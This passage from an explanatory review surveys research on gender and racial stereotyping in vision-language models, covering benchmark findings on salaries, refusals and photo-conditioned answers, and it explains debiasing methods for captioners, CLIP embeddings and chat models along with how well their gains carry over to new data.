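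In one task, researchers showed the models two versions of a photograph and made them choose which person seemed to have a higher income, which seemed better educated, or which they would feel more comfortable asking for directions. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and kept a result only if the model chose the same person both times. The models more often chose men as having the higher income and women as the person to approach. On income, they favoured nearly every other group over Black women.

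The table gives the share of group pairings, such as Black women against white men, in which one group was chosen in more than 90% of the comparisons.

| Model | Income | Education | Comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59% | 16% | 28% |

These figures come from models that were instructed to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if the judgements were socially undesirable. The results therefore show that the models can apply stereotypes on request, not that they would do so unprompted.

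The other two tasks did not ask for society's view. In one, the models saw a single picture and chose one of six salary bands. All four models with usable answers assigned men higher salaries than women (the fifth, DeepSeek-VL2, mostly repeated the same option). But there were only 48 source photographs, so the researchers repeatedly resampled them to see how much the gender gaps in salary and education depended on which photographs were used. Only one of the eight gaps was clearly different from zero.

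In the last task, which came closest to a real decision, the model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary after receiving a job title, a short biography and a portrait. Each of 50 biographies per occupation appeared with all 80 portraits for that occupation, so each biography was paired with every combination of race and gender. Race had a statistically significant effect on Llama's recommendations in all six occupations. Gemini's recommendations varied with race for cooks, nurses and teachers, and with gender for cooks and lawyers. For GPT-5, only one of twelve tests was significant (race, for doctors), which is about what chance would produce, although its overall race effect narrowly missed significance.

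GPT-5 gave strongly stereotyped answers when asked how society judges faces, but its salary recommendations barely depended on the face when it also had a biography. Those answers alone would poorly predict how it behaves as a hiring assistant.

### Pictures that leave gender open

Stereotypes also affect answers when the picture lacks the information the question asks for. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that models defaulted to "male" when guessing the gender of faceless workers, with some exceptions. All four models labelled most of the makeup artists "female", and three did the same for most of the nurses.

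Because those pictures were synthetic, the researchers repeated the test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses whose gender was unclear. The answers closely matched those for the synthetic pictures, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of the image generator, at least for those two occupations.

The male default seems to arise when a model processes an image, rather than from the names of the occupations. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave a model only the word "nurse", "florist" or "librarian", its internal association with women grew stronger towards the output, but with a picture the association faded. The default also predates the training that turns a model into an assistant, as Qwen2-VL showed a milder form of it before that training.

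Small visual details can shift these associations. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the model's internal association with women, and a pink hat roughly halved the association of construction workers with men. Adding a "female" signal to the model's middle layers changed its guess from "male" to "female", while a random signal of the same size had no such effect. This suggests that the internal associations influence the model's answers.

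### Examples in the prompt

A few worked examples in the prompt can change a model's bias without retraining. When Xiang and colleagues made models choose between "his" and "her" for a person at work, eight examples that showed only women reversed MiniCPM-o's bias. Its error rate went from 27.5 points higher for women to 27.2 points higher for men.

The effect could be even larger in pictures with two people. Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after eight examples of men, compared with 9.7% after eight examples of women. In general, the examples reduced pronoun accuracy most for the gender they left out.

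Choosing examples that resemble the new picture, a common way to improve results, did not prevent bias. The captioning collection contained 538 pictures of men and 267 of women, so this method mostly retrieved pictures of men. Balancing the collection helped only partly, because the pictures most similar to a given photograph could still mostly show one gender.

The gender of the examples made almost no difference to ordinary question answering. Across the three models Xiang and colleagues tested on that task, it changed the gap in error rates between women and men by at most 1.8 points. They argue that examples affect gender bias only when the output contains gendered language. For example, a preference for "his" over "her" cannot cause an error if the correct answer is "a red umbrella".

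### When models refuse the test

Many benchmarks ask a model to judge the people pictured, such as which of two people is more intelligent. Developers now train chat models to decline such questions, so researchers have little to measure. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks, and human reviewers counted the replies that gave no usable answer.

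| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma3-27B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| VLA-gender | 97% | 98% | 90% | 86% | 71% |
| Pairs | 52% | 81% | 35% | 41% | 61% |

A model that refuses 98% of 300 prompts answers only about six, too few to compare groups. Refusals here include replies such as "Unsure", which may be the most accurate answer to a question about a stranger's intelligence, so a high refusal rate is not in itself a fault. Whether it is fair depends on what the user needs. Open models also refuse often, and Qwen2.5-VL refused more often than GPT-5 on SBBench and ModScan.

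### A user's photograph as context

Hirota and colleagues avoided refusals by asking about something other than the person in the picture. They attached a FairFace portrait with the words "I've attached my photo" and then gave the model one of three unrelated tasks:

- write a short story about an imaginary person, including the character's job, education and personality
- explain a term such as "entropy" or "counterpoint"
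- answer a college-level exam question.

None of the five models in the refusal test declined. If the photograph has no influence, the results should be the same for every group of users, apart from chance. The researchers measured departures from that with a score from 0 to 100. For stories, they took each character attribute, such as the job "nurse", and calculated what share of the stories containing it came from each group's photographs:

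score = 100 × ½ × the sum over groups of |group's share − 1/G| ÷ (1 − 1/G)

Here G is the number of groups. If 75% of the stories about mechanics came with photographs of men, the gender score for "mechanic" would be 50. The researchers then averaged the scores over all attributes. For explanations, another language model picked the more technical version, and the score measured how unevenly those picks were spread across the groups. For exam questions, the score measured differences in accuracy.

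Twenty models took part. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Exam questions, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.33 | 19.50 | 4.91 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 14.53 | 16.80 | 3.59 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.57 | 17.67 | 3.36 | 1.27 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.64 | 23.70 | 11.64 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4o | 26.29 | 21.19 | 6.88 | 1.47 |
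| InternVL3-14B | 37.57 | 24.52 | 14.41 | 1.63 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.03 | 26.49 | 2.85 | 1.36 |

A score of 14.53 corresponds to a gender split of about 57% to 43%, and a score of 48.03 to a split of about 74% to 26%. The differences often followed stereotypes. GPT-4o wrote about mechanics for male users and nurses for female users, and it made characters middle-class for white users and poor for Black users.

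However, the story scores probably overstate the bias. Small numbers rarely split evenly, so even a model that ignored the photograph would score above 0. If a job appeared in only ten stories, chance alone would give it an average score of about 25, and with 100 stories, about 8. Hirota and colleagues report no chance baseline, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's 14.53 is bias. A model could also score higher just because it invents more unusual jobs.

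Chance matters less for the explanations, where there were many more comparisons for each subject. Chance alone would produce a gender score of roughly 2. InternVL3-14B's 14.41 is therefore clearly a real difference, while InternVL3.5-14B's 2.85 is close to what an unbiased model might get. The exam scores are small in practical terms. If GPT-5 answered 90% of the questions correctly, its score of 0.50 would mean a gap of less than one percentage point between men and women.

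A model's score on one task was a poor predictor of its score on another, with correlations between tasks ranging from −0.11 to 0.21. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, had the highest gender score for stories but one of the lower ones for explanations. A developer who reduces bias in stories therefore cannot assume that explanations have improved too.

Commercial models did better than open ones in stories, averaging 19.0 across gender and race against 29.3, but hardly any better in explanations. Hirota and colleagues suggest this is because companies keep monitoring and correcting their models after release, but they did not test this, and companies disclose too little about their training to rule out other causes. Neither model size nor safety training consistently explained the difference. Gemma3-12B had safety training and still scored 42.66 for gender in stories. Telling a model not to judge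 people by their appearance barely helped, lowering Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 27.32 to 25.22.

### Bias or personalisation?

Hirota and colleagues argue that differences in answers between users reflect bias rather than personalisation, because a face reveals nothing about what a person knows or likes. If a model gives a man a more technical explanation than a woman, it must have inferred their expertise from their gender, which is a stereotype. They hold this view even though someone who attaches a photograph might want an answer that suits them, and the prompt for explanations ended with a request to explain the term "so that I can understand it". They left age out of the study because a simpler explanation for a child would be reasonable.

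This reply works well for explanations but less well for stories. The researchers don't count it as bias when a model gives a female user a female character, but they do count the character's job. A model that matched the character's gender to the user's and gave female characters typically female jobs would get a high score, even if the story stereotyped only the character and the model assumed nothing about the user's career. Comparing only stories with characters of the same gender would separate stereotypes about characters from assumptions about users.

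### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all four commercial models in that study, as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Chen and colleagues tested. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used images to test Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 for gender or racial stereotypes, although the developers may have run such tests themselves.

The closest evidence comes from slightly older models and other kinds of tests. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, that the model performed similarly to its predecessors on prompts about bias, but did not distinguish between text and images. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) used images, but tested recognition rather than stereotyping. It found that a Gemini model and two of three open models identified men's gender correctly 2%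 to 5% more often than women's.

More recent models still answer differently when a written prompt describes a different demographic group. *RupeeBias* (2026) compared models' answers to economic questions from India when only the demographic description in the prompt changed. The answers differed by an average of 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19.0% for GPT 5.4. It is unknown whether a photograph would have a similar effect on these models.

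## How debiasing methods work

Debiasing methods can retrain a captioner, correct the embeddings that a CLIP-style encoder produces, or adjust a chat model while it is writing. Most leave the original encoders unchanged, because retraining a model such as CLIP on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs would cost too much. Instead, they add a small correction, usually derived from labelled faces or a handful of phrases. The correction works on new pictures only if gender or race shows up in them the way it did in that material.

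### Training a captioner to look at the person

The Equalizer adds two penalties to a captioner's ordinary training. In ordinary training, the penalty (or loss) is high when the captioner gives a low probability to the word that a human annotator wrote. For the first addition, the appearance confusion loss, Hendricks and colleagues covered the person in each training image with the image's average colour. Wherever the annotator had written "man" or "woman", they then penalised any difference between the two probabilities:

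appearance confusion loss = | P("woman" | covered image) − P("man" | covered image) |

Suppose a captioning model is given a photo of a snowboarder with the person blanked out. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "man" and 0.2 to "woman", the loss is the difference, 0.4. The loss falls to 0 only when the two words are equally likely, so training should stop the model from treating the snowboard as evidence of a man.

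The confident loss applies to the uncovered image. When the annotator wrote "woman", it is:

confident loss = P("man") ÷ P("woman")

If a captioner gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3 for a picture of a woman, its loss is 0.4, the ratio of the wrong gender's probability to the right one's. A captioner that gives them 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93 has the same loss, so this penalty trains a captioner to favour the right gender over the wrong one, but not to choose a gendered word over "person". Giving gender words more weight in the ordinary loss does train it to name a gender, and Hendricks and colleagues found that this raised the error rate on COCO slightly, from 12.9% to 13.4%.

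The full training loss is the ordinary loss plus the confident loss plus ten times the appearance confusion loss. With both added losses, the error rate on COCO fell to 7.0%, compared with 7.9% with the confident loss alone and 9.8% with the appearance confusion loss alone. In images where at least four annotators had mentioned gender, the captioner wrote "woman" for 74.6% of the women, up from 62.8%, but "man" for 75.9% of the men, down from 86.2%. It used neutral words for 18.5% of the men, up from 8.1%, and did not mistake more men for women.

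This training requires human-written captions and an outline of every person. COCO includes the outlines, and a person detector could produce them for other datasets. Because the outline includes clothes, the captioner can still learn to infer gender from a suit or a dress. What it learns carries over only where women and men dress much as they do in COCO.

### Learned corrections to embeddings

The lightest correction for CLIP-style models changes only the search phrase. In Prompt Array, Berg and colleagues put two trainable vectors in front of each query, where extra words would go, and keep both of CLIP's encoders fixed.

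The training is adversarial. A small network, the adversary, predicts a face's gender using only the face's match scores for ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person". Training improves the adversary's predictions while adjusting the two vectors to make them worse. If the scores no longer reveal gender, a search with those queries cannot favour one gender.

A model could achieve this by giving every image the same score, but it would then be useless. Berg and colleagues therefore also trained the vectors to match ordinary photographs with their captions. Without this matching task, the bias measures fell by 69% to 80%, but performance on other tasks dropped by up to 25%. With it, the bias measures fell by 52% to 65% and performance barely changed.

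Prompt Array needs faces labelled by gender and a list of queries whose results should not depend on gender. Choosing the queries takes judgement. Berg and colleagues accept, for example, that "19th century dockworker" should return mostly men. All ten training queries describe character or attractiveness. To help a picture editor, the two vectors must also reduce bias in searches for jobs and activities.

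Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, corrected the image embedding instead. They add a learned vector, the residual, to each one:

corrected embedding = original embedding + R(original embedding)

R is a single layer of weights. Before training it, Seth and colleagues train a classifier on FairFace to predict race, age and gender from CLIP's image embeddings. They then adjust R towards three goals: the corrected embedding should stay close to the original, the classifier should get the person's group wrong, and its predictions should have low confidence. The last goal matters because a correction that swapped women's embeddings with men's would make the classifier wrong about gender every time, yet anyone could recover the gender by reversing its answers.

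DeAR needs labels for every trait it removes. It also relies on a single pretrained classifier, so R only has to prevent that classifier from detecting gender, and only in FairFace's cropped faces. The training images don't show people at work or from behind.

Debiasing only one encoder can misalign the image and text embeddings. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) found that the two encoders also have different biases. The image embeddings linked men with careers, for instance, while the clearest biases in the text embeddings concerned race and the link between gender and science. Their method, Joint V-L, trains one small module that estimates the biased part of any image or text embedding and subtracts it.

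Two losses train the module. The alignment loss compares the biased part of a picture with the biased part of its caption, and pushes them towards the same pattern of similarities to other recent pictures and captions. The counterfactual loss uses pairs such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer". After the subtraction, either phrase should match pictures as well as the original phrase did. The aim is to remove the information about gender but keep the information about the dancer. The counterfactual loss accounts for most of the debiasing. On FairFace, the dataset used to train the module, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.218 to 0.080 with both losses, to 0.095 with only the counterfactual loss, and to 0.167 with only the alignment loss.

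Joint V-L also needs labelled faces, because the labels supply the words for the captions. The counterfactual pairs are text only. Zhang and colleagues decided against generating matching pictures because it would have been expensive and the results would not always have been faithful, so the module never compares two pictures that differ only in the person's gender.

### Removing dimensions

CLIP-clip deletes part of the embedding and requires no training. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) introduced it for image search. An embedding from the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP is a list of 512 numbers, called dimensions. For each dimension, the developer takes a set of labelled faces and calculates how much the number reveals about gender:

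mutual information = the sum of P(x, g) × ln[P(x, g) ÷ (P(x) × P(g))] over all values x and groups g

The score is 0 if the number provides no information. The developer then deletes the same highest-scoring dimensions from every image and text embedding.

Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, object that CLIP-clip treats each dimension as independent of the others. Suppose two dimensions are each +1 or −1 equally often for both genders, but their signs always match for women and always differ for men. Each dimension has a mutual information of 0 with gender, so CLIP-clip keeps both, although together they reveal gender perfectly. Zhang and colleagues also object that the dimension that reveals gender in pictures may not be the one that reveals it in text.

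SFID (Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing), proposed by Jung and colleagues, identifies embedding dimensions that help predict gender, alone or in combination. They train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict gender from FairFace embeddings. Each tree checks several dimensions in turn, so the forest can detect patterns that no single dimension shows. They then replace the values in the 50 dimensions that contributed most to the predictions with averages over faces whose gender the forest predicted with at most 70% confidence. Every image then has the same values in those 50 dimensions, so they no longer distinguish women from men.

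Overwriting the 50 dimensions with averages keeps the embedding at its full length, which matters for captioners such as ClipCap because their language model takes a fixed number of inputs. Zeros would also keep the length but could produce an embedding unlike any real picture's. In a search test with XVLM, another image-text matching model, the right picture came first for 73.8% of captions with averages, 71.6% with zeros and 68.3% with random noise. Without debiasing, the figure was 81.4%, so the 50 dimensions evidently held information about more than gender.

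Both methods need labelled examples. SFID can also correct a text encoder, and Jung and colleagues used short biographies labelled by gender to do this. Both methods also set the list of dimensions in advance, so they depend on gender occupying the same dimensions in a street scene as in a cropped face.

### Projection

Gender may not sit in particular dimensions at all. It may correspond to a direction that mixes many of them, and projection removes such a direction using nothing but text. The developer encodes "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" and subtracts one embedding from the other. Most of what the phrases share, including "doctor", cancels out. What remains points from female to male, and scaling it to length 1 gives the gender direction g. For any embedding z:

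projected z = z − (z · g) g

The product z · g measures how far z extends along the gender direction g. The developer subtracts (z · g)g from z, then rescales the result to length 1.

In a simplified example, embeddings have two dimensions instead of hundreds, with gender on the first axis and everything else on the second. The query "a photo of a doctor" has the embedding z = (0.6, 0.8), which leans towards male. The gender direction is g = (1, 0), so z · g is 0.6. Subtracting the gender component, (0.6, 0), leaves (0, 0.8), and dividing by its length of 0.8 gives (0, 1).

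If the collection contains a male doctor at (0.6, 0.8) and a female doctor at (−0.6, 0.8), the query's cosine similarity before projection is 1.00 with the man and 0.28 with the woman. After projection, it is 0.80 with both.

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* removes more than this difference, because its projection takes out everything along the embeddings of the group phrases themselves. A few phrases give only a rough estimate of the directions to remove, so a second step, calibration, adjusts the projection until pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" are close together. Lian and colleagues point out that if the group phrases contain the word "doctor", the projection also removes part of that word's meaning. The example above is an extreme case, since the phrases at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) together span the whole plane and removing everything along them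 would leave nothing.

Projection requires no labelled pictures, but the direction to remove has to come from words. If the gender direction in CLIP's text embeddings differs from the one in its image embeddings, subtracting the text direction from a picture's embedding will leave some gender information in place and may remove other information. To correct for this, Pang, Qiao and colleagues, in *CABIN*, train a small network on ordinary web images and captions to convert a text embedding into the matching image embedding. They convert phrases such as "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse", then remove the difference between the two results from the image embeddings. This method needs no labelled faces, but the converted embeddings have to resemble those of real photographs.

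### The closed-form method

Lian and colleagues remove part of the difference between groups and nothing else. Their method is closed-form, meaning a formula gives the corrected embedding without training.

A language model first rewrites the query for each group in several ways, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor". Averaging the embeddings of these versions gives one reference point per group, and the differences between the reference points define the directions to correct. Two groups produce one direction, and seven produce up to six. The method can also handle combined groups such as older women.

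Any embedding then splits into a part along those directions, with length a, and a part at right angles to them, with length b. For (0.6, 0.8), a is 0.6 and b is 0.8. The method keeps both parts but shortens the group part to a new length α and lengthens the other to compensate, so the total length stays 1. Two quantities pull against each other:

leakage = α

lost meaning = 1 − (cosine between the corrected and the original embedding) = 1 − αa − b√(1 − α²)

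Lowering α reduces leakage but moves the embedding further from the original. Lian and colleagues choose

α = (E − b√(E² − a²)) ÷ (E² + b²), where E = a + (1 − b) ÷ a

At this value, the fraction of the original leakage that remains equals the loss of meaning as a fraction of the worst possible loss. For (0.6, 0.8), both are about 40%.

| Version | Embedding | Leakage | Lost meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
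| Original | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Closed-form | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Full projection | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.20 |

The choice is Pareto-optimal, which means no other embedding has less leakage without losing more meaning. But full projection and the untouched original are also Pareto-optimal. Preferring the point between them is a decision to treat leakage and meaning as equally important when nobody knows what the model will be used for.

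The method comes with a bound on how much the match between a picture and a text can change:

change in cosine ≤ √(2 × lost meaning of the image) + √(2 × lost meaning of the text)

If both embeddings have the same proportions as the example, the cosine can change by up to 0.80, so the bound rules out very little. The bound is more useful when the group part is small. With a = 0.1 for both embeddings, the cosine can change by at most about 0.12.

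Even with a tight bound, the model can lose accuracy, because two captions may match a picture almost equally well and a tiny change can reverse their order. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers distances between embeddings, not accuracy on any task. When they searched COCO with CLIP's ViT-L/14 version, the share of captions whose picture appeared in the top five fell from 83.8% to 81.1% after debiasing. The bound does not ensure fairness either. Leakage measures how far an embedding extends along a direction built from phrases, and embeddings with little leakage can still produce more errors for women than for men.

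### Fine-tuning chat models

A chat model turns a picture into many internal vectors and writes its answer from them word by word, so a developer has no single embedding to correct. One option is to train the model further on counterfactual images. Cheng, Guo and colleagues, in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, generated about 60,000 such images for 18 concepts, including "pleasant", "science" and "earning money". For each concept, they varied the person shown across two genders, two age groups and seven races. Their prompts to the image generator also described visible signs of the concept, such as a friendly smile for "pleasant", so a model trained on these images can learn to use the smile and ignore the person's group.

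Balanced images alone treat every example equally, even where the model's stereotype is strong. Cheng and colleagues therefore give more weight to examples that contradict the stereotype:

weight = group's true share of a concept ÷ group's share in the model's answers

Suppose women appear in half of the "science" pictures but in only a quarter of the pictures the model labels "science". Each science picture of a woman then counts double, and each one of a man counts two-thirds. If a person's race or age distorts the labels more than gender does, the method bases the weight on that trait instead. Before each round of training, the method also drops some pictures that fit the stereotype and repeats some that contradict it.

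On new images from the same generated collection, LLaVA-7B's score on a variant of MaxSkew fell from 1.48 to 0.81 with plain fine-tuning and to 0.56 with the full method. Generating the images supplies the group labels, but experts had to filter the images and kept only about 12,000 of more than 50,000 for the test set. The approach also depends on real photographs conveying "science" or "pleasant" through the same visual cues as the generated ones.

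### Changing a chat model while it writes

Other methods leave the trained model unchanged and intervene while it produces an answer. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the model's answer to a picture with its answer to an imagined version showing a person from another group.

One debiasing method changes a model's internal representation of a picture and leaves the picture unchanged. It trains simple classifiers on 1,000 labelled images per group to find the direction that separates the groups in each layer of the model's image encoder. When a user submits a picture of a woman, the method shifts the picture's representation along that direction, away from "female". The model then calculates next-word probabilities from both the original and the shifted representations, and the method merges the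 two sets.

Suppose the model gives "doctor" 80% and "nurse" 20% for a picture of a man, and "doctor" 40% and "nurse" 60% for an otherwise identical picture of a woman. Merging the two sets of scores with equal weight gives "doctor" about 62%. If the shift works equally well in both directions, the result is the same whichever picture the user submits.

The full method merges the two versions' scores at the layer where they differ most, gives more weight to the version with the more certain prediction for a word, and excludes words that were very unlikely for the original picture. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "legal secretary", a probability of 93.7% for one picture and 77.3% for its counterpart of the other gender. The method changed these probabilities to 75.5% and 82.2%, which shrank the gap from 16.4 to 6.6 points but made the model less sure of the correct answer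 for the first picture.

Xiao and colleagues chose how far to shift the representation separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the benchmark's data. A developer who moves to a new kind of image may therefore need to tune the method again, and the group directions may not apply to the new images.

Another approach changes which parts of the input the model draws on. In a chat model, a mechanism called attention sets how much each word or image patch contributes to the next step. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) restricts attention so that the words draw mainly on the image patches. It adds minus infinity to the scores of unwanted connections, which reduces their contribution to zero. The idea is that stereotypes come largely from the language model, so an answer that depends more on the picture should be less stereotyped.

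ViD needs no group labels and no training beyond a one-time choice of layers, but the image must contain the answer. When a helmet hides a person's face, for example, increasing the model's attention to the image adds no evidence of gender and may give the background more influence.

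## How much of a debiasing gain survives on new data

Researchers usually report a debiasing gain as the fall in a bias score on the source dataset, or on held-out images of the same kind. To learn whether the gain carries over, they have to test the debiased model on different images, or score its output another way, and measure the change in bias again. The results range from nearly the full gain to an increase in bias.

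### Two early tests on captioners

Tang and colleagues made two versions of the COCO-GB benchmark from COCO's pictures, changing which objects appear with which gender. V1 is a balanced test set of 500 women and 500 men. Averaged across COCO's 80 object types, the share of an object's appearances that are with a man rather than a woman is 65% in the training images and 52% in V1. COCO's usual test images are about as skewed as its training images, so a captioner that infers "man" from a surfboard is usually right there too. The captioners' average gender error rose from 7.7% on the usual test images to 12.1% on V1.

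Part of that rise comes from V1's larger share of women, whom captioners get wrong more often whatever the surroundings. The captioner AdapAtt's error rose from 5.5% to 15.3%. On V1, it was wrong about 26.8% of the women and 3.8% of the men. At those rates, its overall error would have been about 9.6% if three-quarters of the people had been men, as in COCO. The change of surroundings therefore explains roughly 4 of the 10 points, and the larger share of women explains the rest.

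Tang and colleagues then tried to debias a similar captioner, Att, and tested each attempt on V1.

| Training | Women misnamed | Men misnamed | Caption quality (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 4.4% | 95.1 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 24.3% | 7.4% | 93.9 |
| Gender words count ten times as much | 26.4% | 10.5% | 93.5 |
| GAIC | 16.9% | 4.2% | 93.7 |
| GAIC with some outlines of people | 13.1% | 4.0% | 94.6 |

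GAIC (Guided Attention Image Captioning) is their own method. The captioner first writes an ordinary caption, which shows the regions of the picture it used to choose the gender word. The training program then hides those regions and makes the captioner describe what remains, with "person" in place of "man" or "woman". If the captioner had relied on a laptop, the second caption will probably omit the hidden laptop. Training penalises that omission, so the captioner learns to base the gender word on the person instead. The version in the last row also used outlines of the people in 10% of the images.

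V2 is a harder test because Tang and colleagues moved pictures that break the usual pattern, such as women with skateboards, from the training set into a test set of 10,000. The comparison methods all did worse on V2 than on V1, while GAIC did about equally well on both. Its gain carried over to pictures where men and women appeared with different objects, although the photographs and captions still came from COCO.

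The Equalizer trains a captioner to look at the person, but its gain did not hold under a different measure of bias. In the study that introduced LIC, Hirota and colleagues scored the same captioner with and without the Equalizer, using COCO images both times.

| Measure | Without the Equalizer | With the Equalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| Bias amplification, standard formula | 6.07 | 5.08 |
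| Influence of objects on the gender word | 2.08 | 3.05 |
| Influence of gender on the objects mentioned | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| LIC for gender | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| LIC for skin tone | 7.6 | 7.2 |

The captioner named the wrong gender less often, but its LIC for gender became the highest of the nine captioners in the study, where the next highest was 9.2. LIC also rose when Hirota and colleagues replaced the text classifier behind it with two versions of the language model BERT. They suggest that a captioner trained to get the gender right also uses more words typical of that gender, including words for things that are not in the picture. The small rise in the influence of gender on objects is consistent with this. However, the score from the standard formula improved, so a researcher who used only that formula and the error rate would have called the Equalizer a success. Skin-tone bias hardly changed.

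### From faces to street scenes

The hardest common test for CLIP-style models is to build a correction on cropped faces and apply it to photographs of people in their surroundings. Han and colleagues published such a comparison in July 2026. The table shows gender MaxSkew for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder and UTKFace as the source dataset. The percentages in brackets are the more common gender's share of the top 1,000 images, calculated from each score assuming a target of equal shares.

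| Method | UTKFace (source) | FairFace (other faces) | FACET (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.114 (56%) | 0.218 (62%) | 0.478 (81%) |
| CLIP-clip | 0.070 (54%) | 0.133 (57%) | 0.459 (79%) |
| Biased Prompts | 0.179 (60%) | 0.161 (59%) | 0.460 (79%) |
| Joint V-L | 0.048 (52%) | 0.101 (55%) | 0.456 (79%) |

Joint V-L, which subtracts an estimate of the biased part from both image and text embeddings, cut MaxSkew by 58% on UTKFace and 54% on FairFace, but only 5% on FACET. Out of 1,000 search results, it replaced about 69 images of the more common gender on FairFace and about 18 on FACET. CLIP-clip, which deletes embedding dimensions, cut MaxSkew by 39% on both UTKFace and FairFace, but only 4% on FACET. Biased Prompts derives its projection from phrases instead of a source dataset, but its effect also varied, raising MaxSkew by more than half on UTKFace and lowering it by a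 quarter on FairFace.

The scores for these three methods exactly match those that Zhang and colleagues had already published when they proposed Joint V-L, so the two papers amount to one measurement. Zhang and colleagues also tested three other versions of CLIP. On those, Joint V-L with UTKFace as its source never cut the FACET score by more than 6%.

A debiasing gain can fail to carry over even from one set of faces to another. In the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, Joint V-L lowered the bias score on FairFace only from 0.185 to 0.175. In the ViT-B/32 version, CLIP-clip raised the score from 0.138 to 0.253.

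For race, the evidence comes only from face datasets, because FACET has no race labels. When Zhang and colleagues built Joint V-L on FairFace, race MaxSkew fell by 33% on FairFace and by 34% on UTKFace, so the whole gain carried over.

### What the FACET score is measured against

Whether a 5% cut on FACET is the near-total failure it appears to be depends on the target share for each gender in MaxSkew, for which Han and colleagues print no formula. Their results show that the target must be an equal share for each gender. Their own method pushes search results towards equal numbers of women and men, and it lowers the FACET score to 0.053. If the target were FACET's own make-up, in which about 23% of the people are women, equal numbers would score about 0.77.

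With that target, even a search that ignored gender would score about 0.43 on FACET, so removing all gender information from the embeddings should lower CLIP's score by only about 0.05. Joint V-L lowered it by 0.022, a little under half of that. The estimate is rough because it is based on counts of people rather than pictures.

A biased search can also score near 0.43. Suppose one query returns 95% men and another returns 60% men. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.18, which average 0.41, slightly better than a search that ignores gender, even though the two queries treat gender very differently. The surplus of men in FACET can hide both a real gain and a real bias, so the 5% figure is weak evidence that the gain was lost. A firmer answer requires measures less sensitive to the mix of people in the collection.

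### Rebalancing each search as it runs

The method that reached 0.053 is RG-TTA (Reward-Gated Test-Time Adaptation). Han and colleagues designed it to adjust CLIP separately for each query during the search.

RG-TTA first tests whether a query needs debiasing. It finds the image that best matches the query and measures how well that image also matches phrases such as "a photo of a female person". If the image's score for the query is less than 0.02 above its average score for those phrases, RG-TTA turns on the balancing step. It did so for 99.8% of the FACET queries, but for only 0.1% of those from ImageNet, an object-recognition benchmark.

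The balancing step works on the 1,024 images that match the query best. It estimates the gender of the person in each one by comparing the image's embedding with average embeddings for women and men from the source dataset. Each image then receives a reward:

reward = (match with the query − average match) − λ × the sum over groups g of [estimated membership in g × (share of g in the 1,024 images − 1 ÷ number of groups)]

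The constant λ sets the strength of the balancing. Suppose the method estimates that 80% of the 1,024 images show men. The sum is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for an image that certainly shows a man, which lowers its reward, and −0.3 for an image that certainly shows a woman, which raises its reward. Ten small updates to the text encoder move the query closer to the images with high rewards. After the search, the method restores the encoder's original weights.

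| Trait and version | UTKFace (source) | FairFace | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, original CLIP | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.478 |
| Gender, RG-TTA | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.053 |
| Age, original CLIP | 0.421 | 0.657 | 0.744 |
| Age, RG-TTA | 0.151 | 0.641 | 0.742 |

The gender result is less surprising because RG-TTA's reward is very close to the metric. MaxSkew measures balance in the top 1,000 images, and RG-TTA optimizes for balance in the top 1,024, in the same collection and for the same query. Joint V-L and CLIP-clip, by contrast, use corrections that were fixed before they were applied to any FACET images. RG-TTA has no access to the annotators' labels, however, so it can succeed only if its own estimates of gender are good enough. The score of 0.053 is good evidence that averages from cropped faces still separate women from men in street scenes. With FairFace as the source, the score was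 0.114, so the choice of faces mattered too. Neither score shows that CLIP's stereotyped associations have weakened, because RG-TTA restores the original weights after each query.

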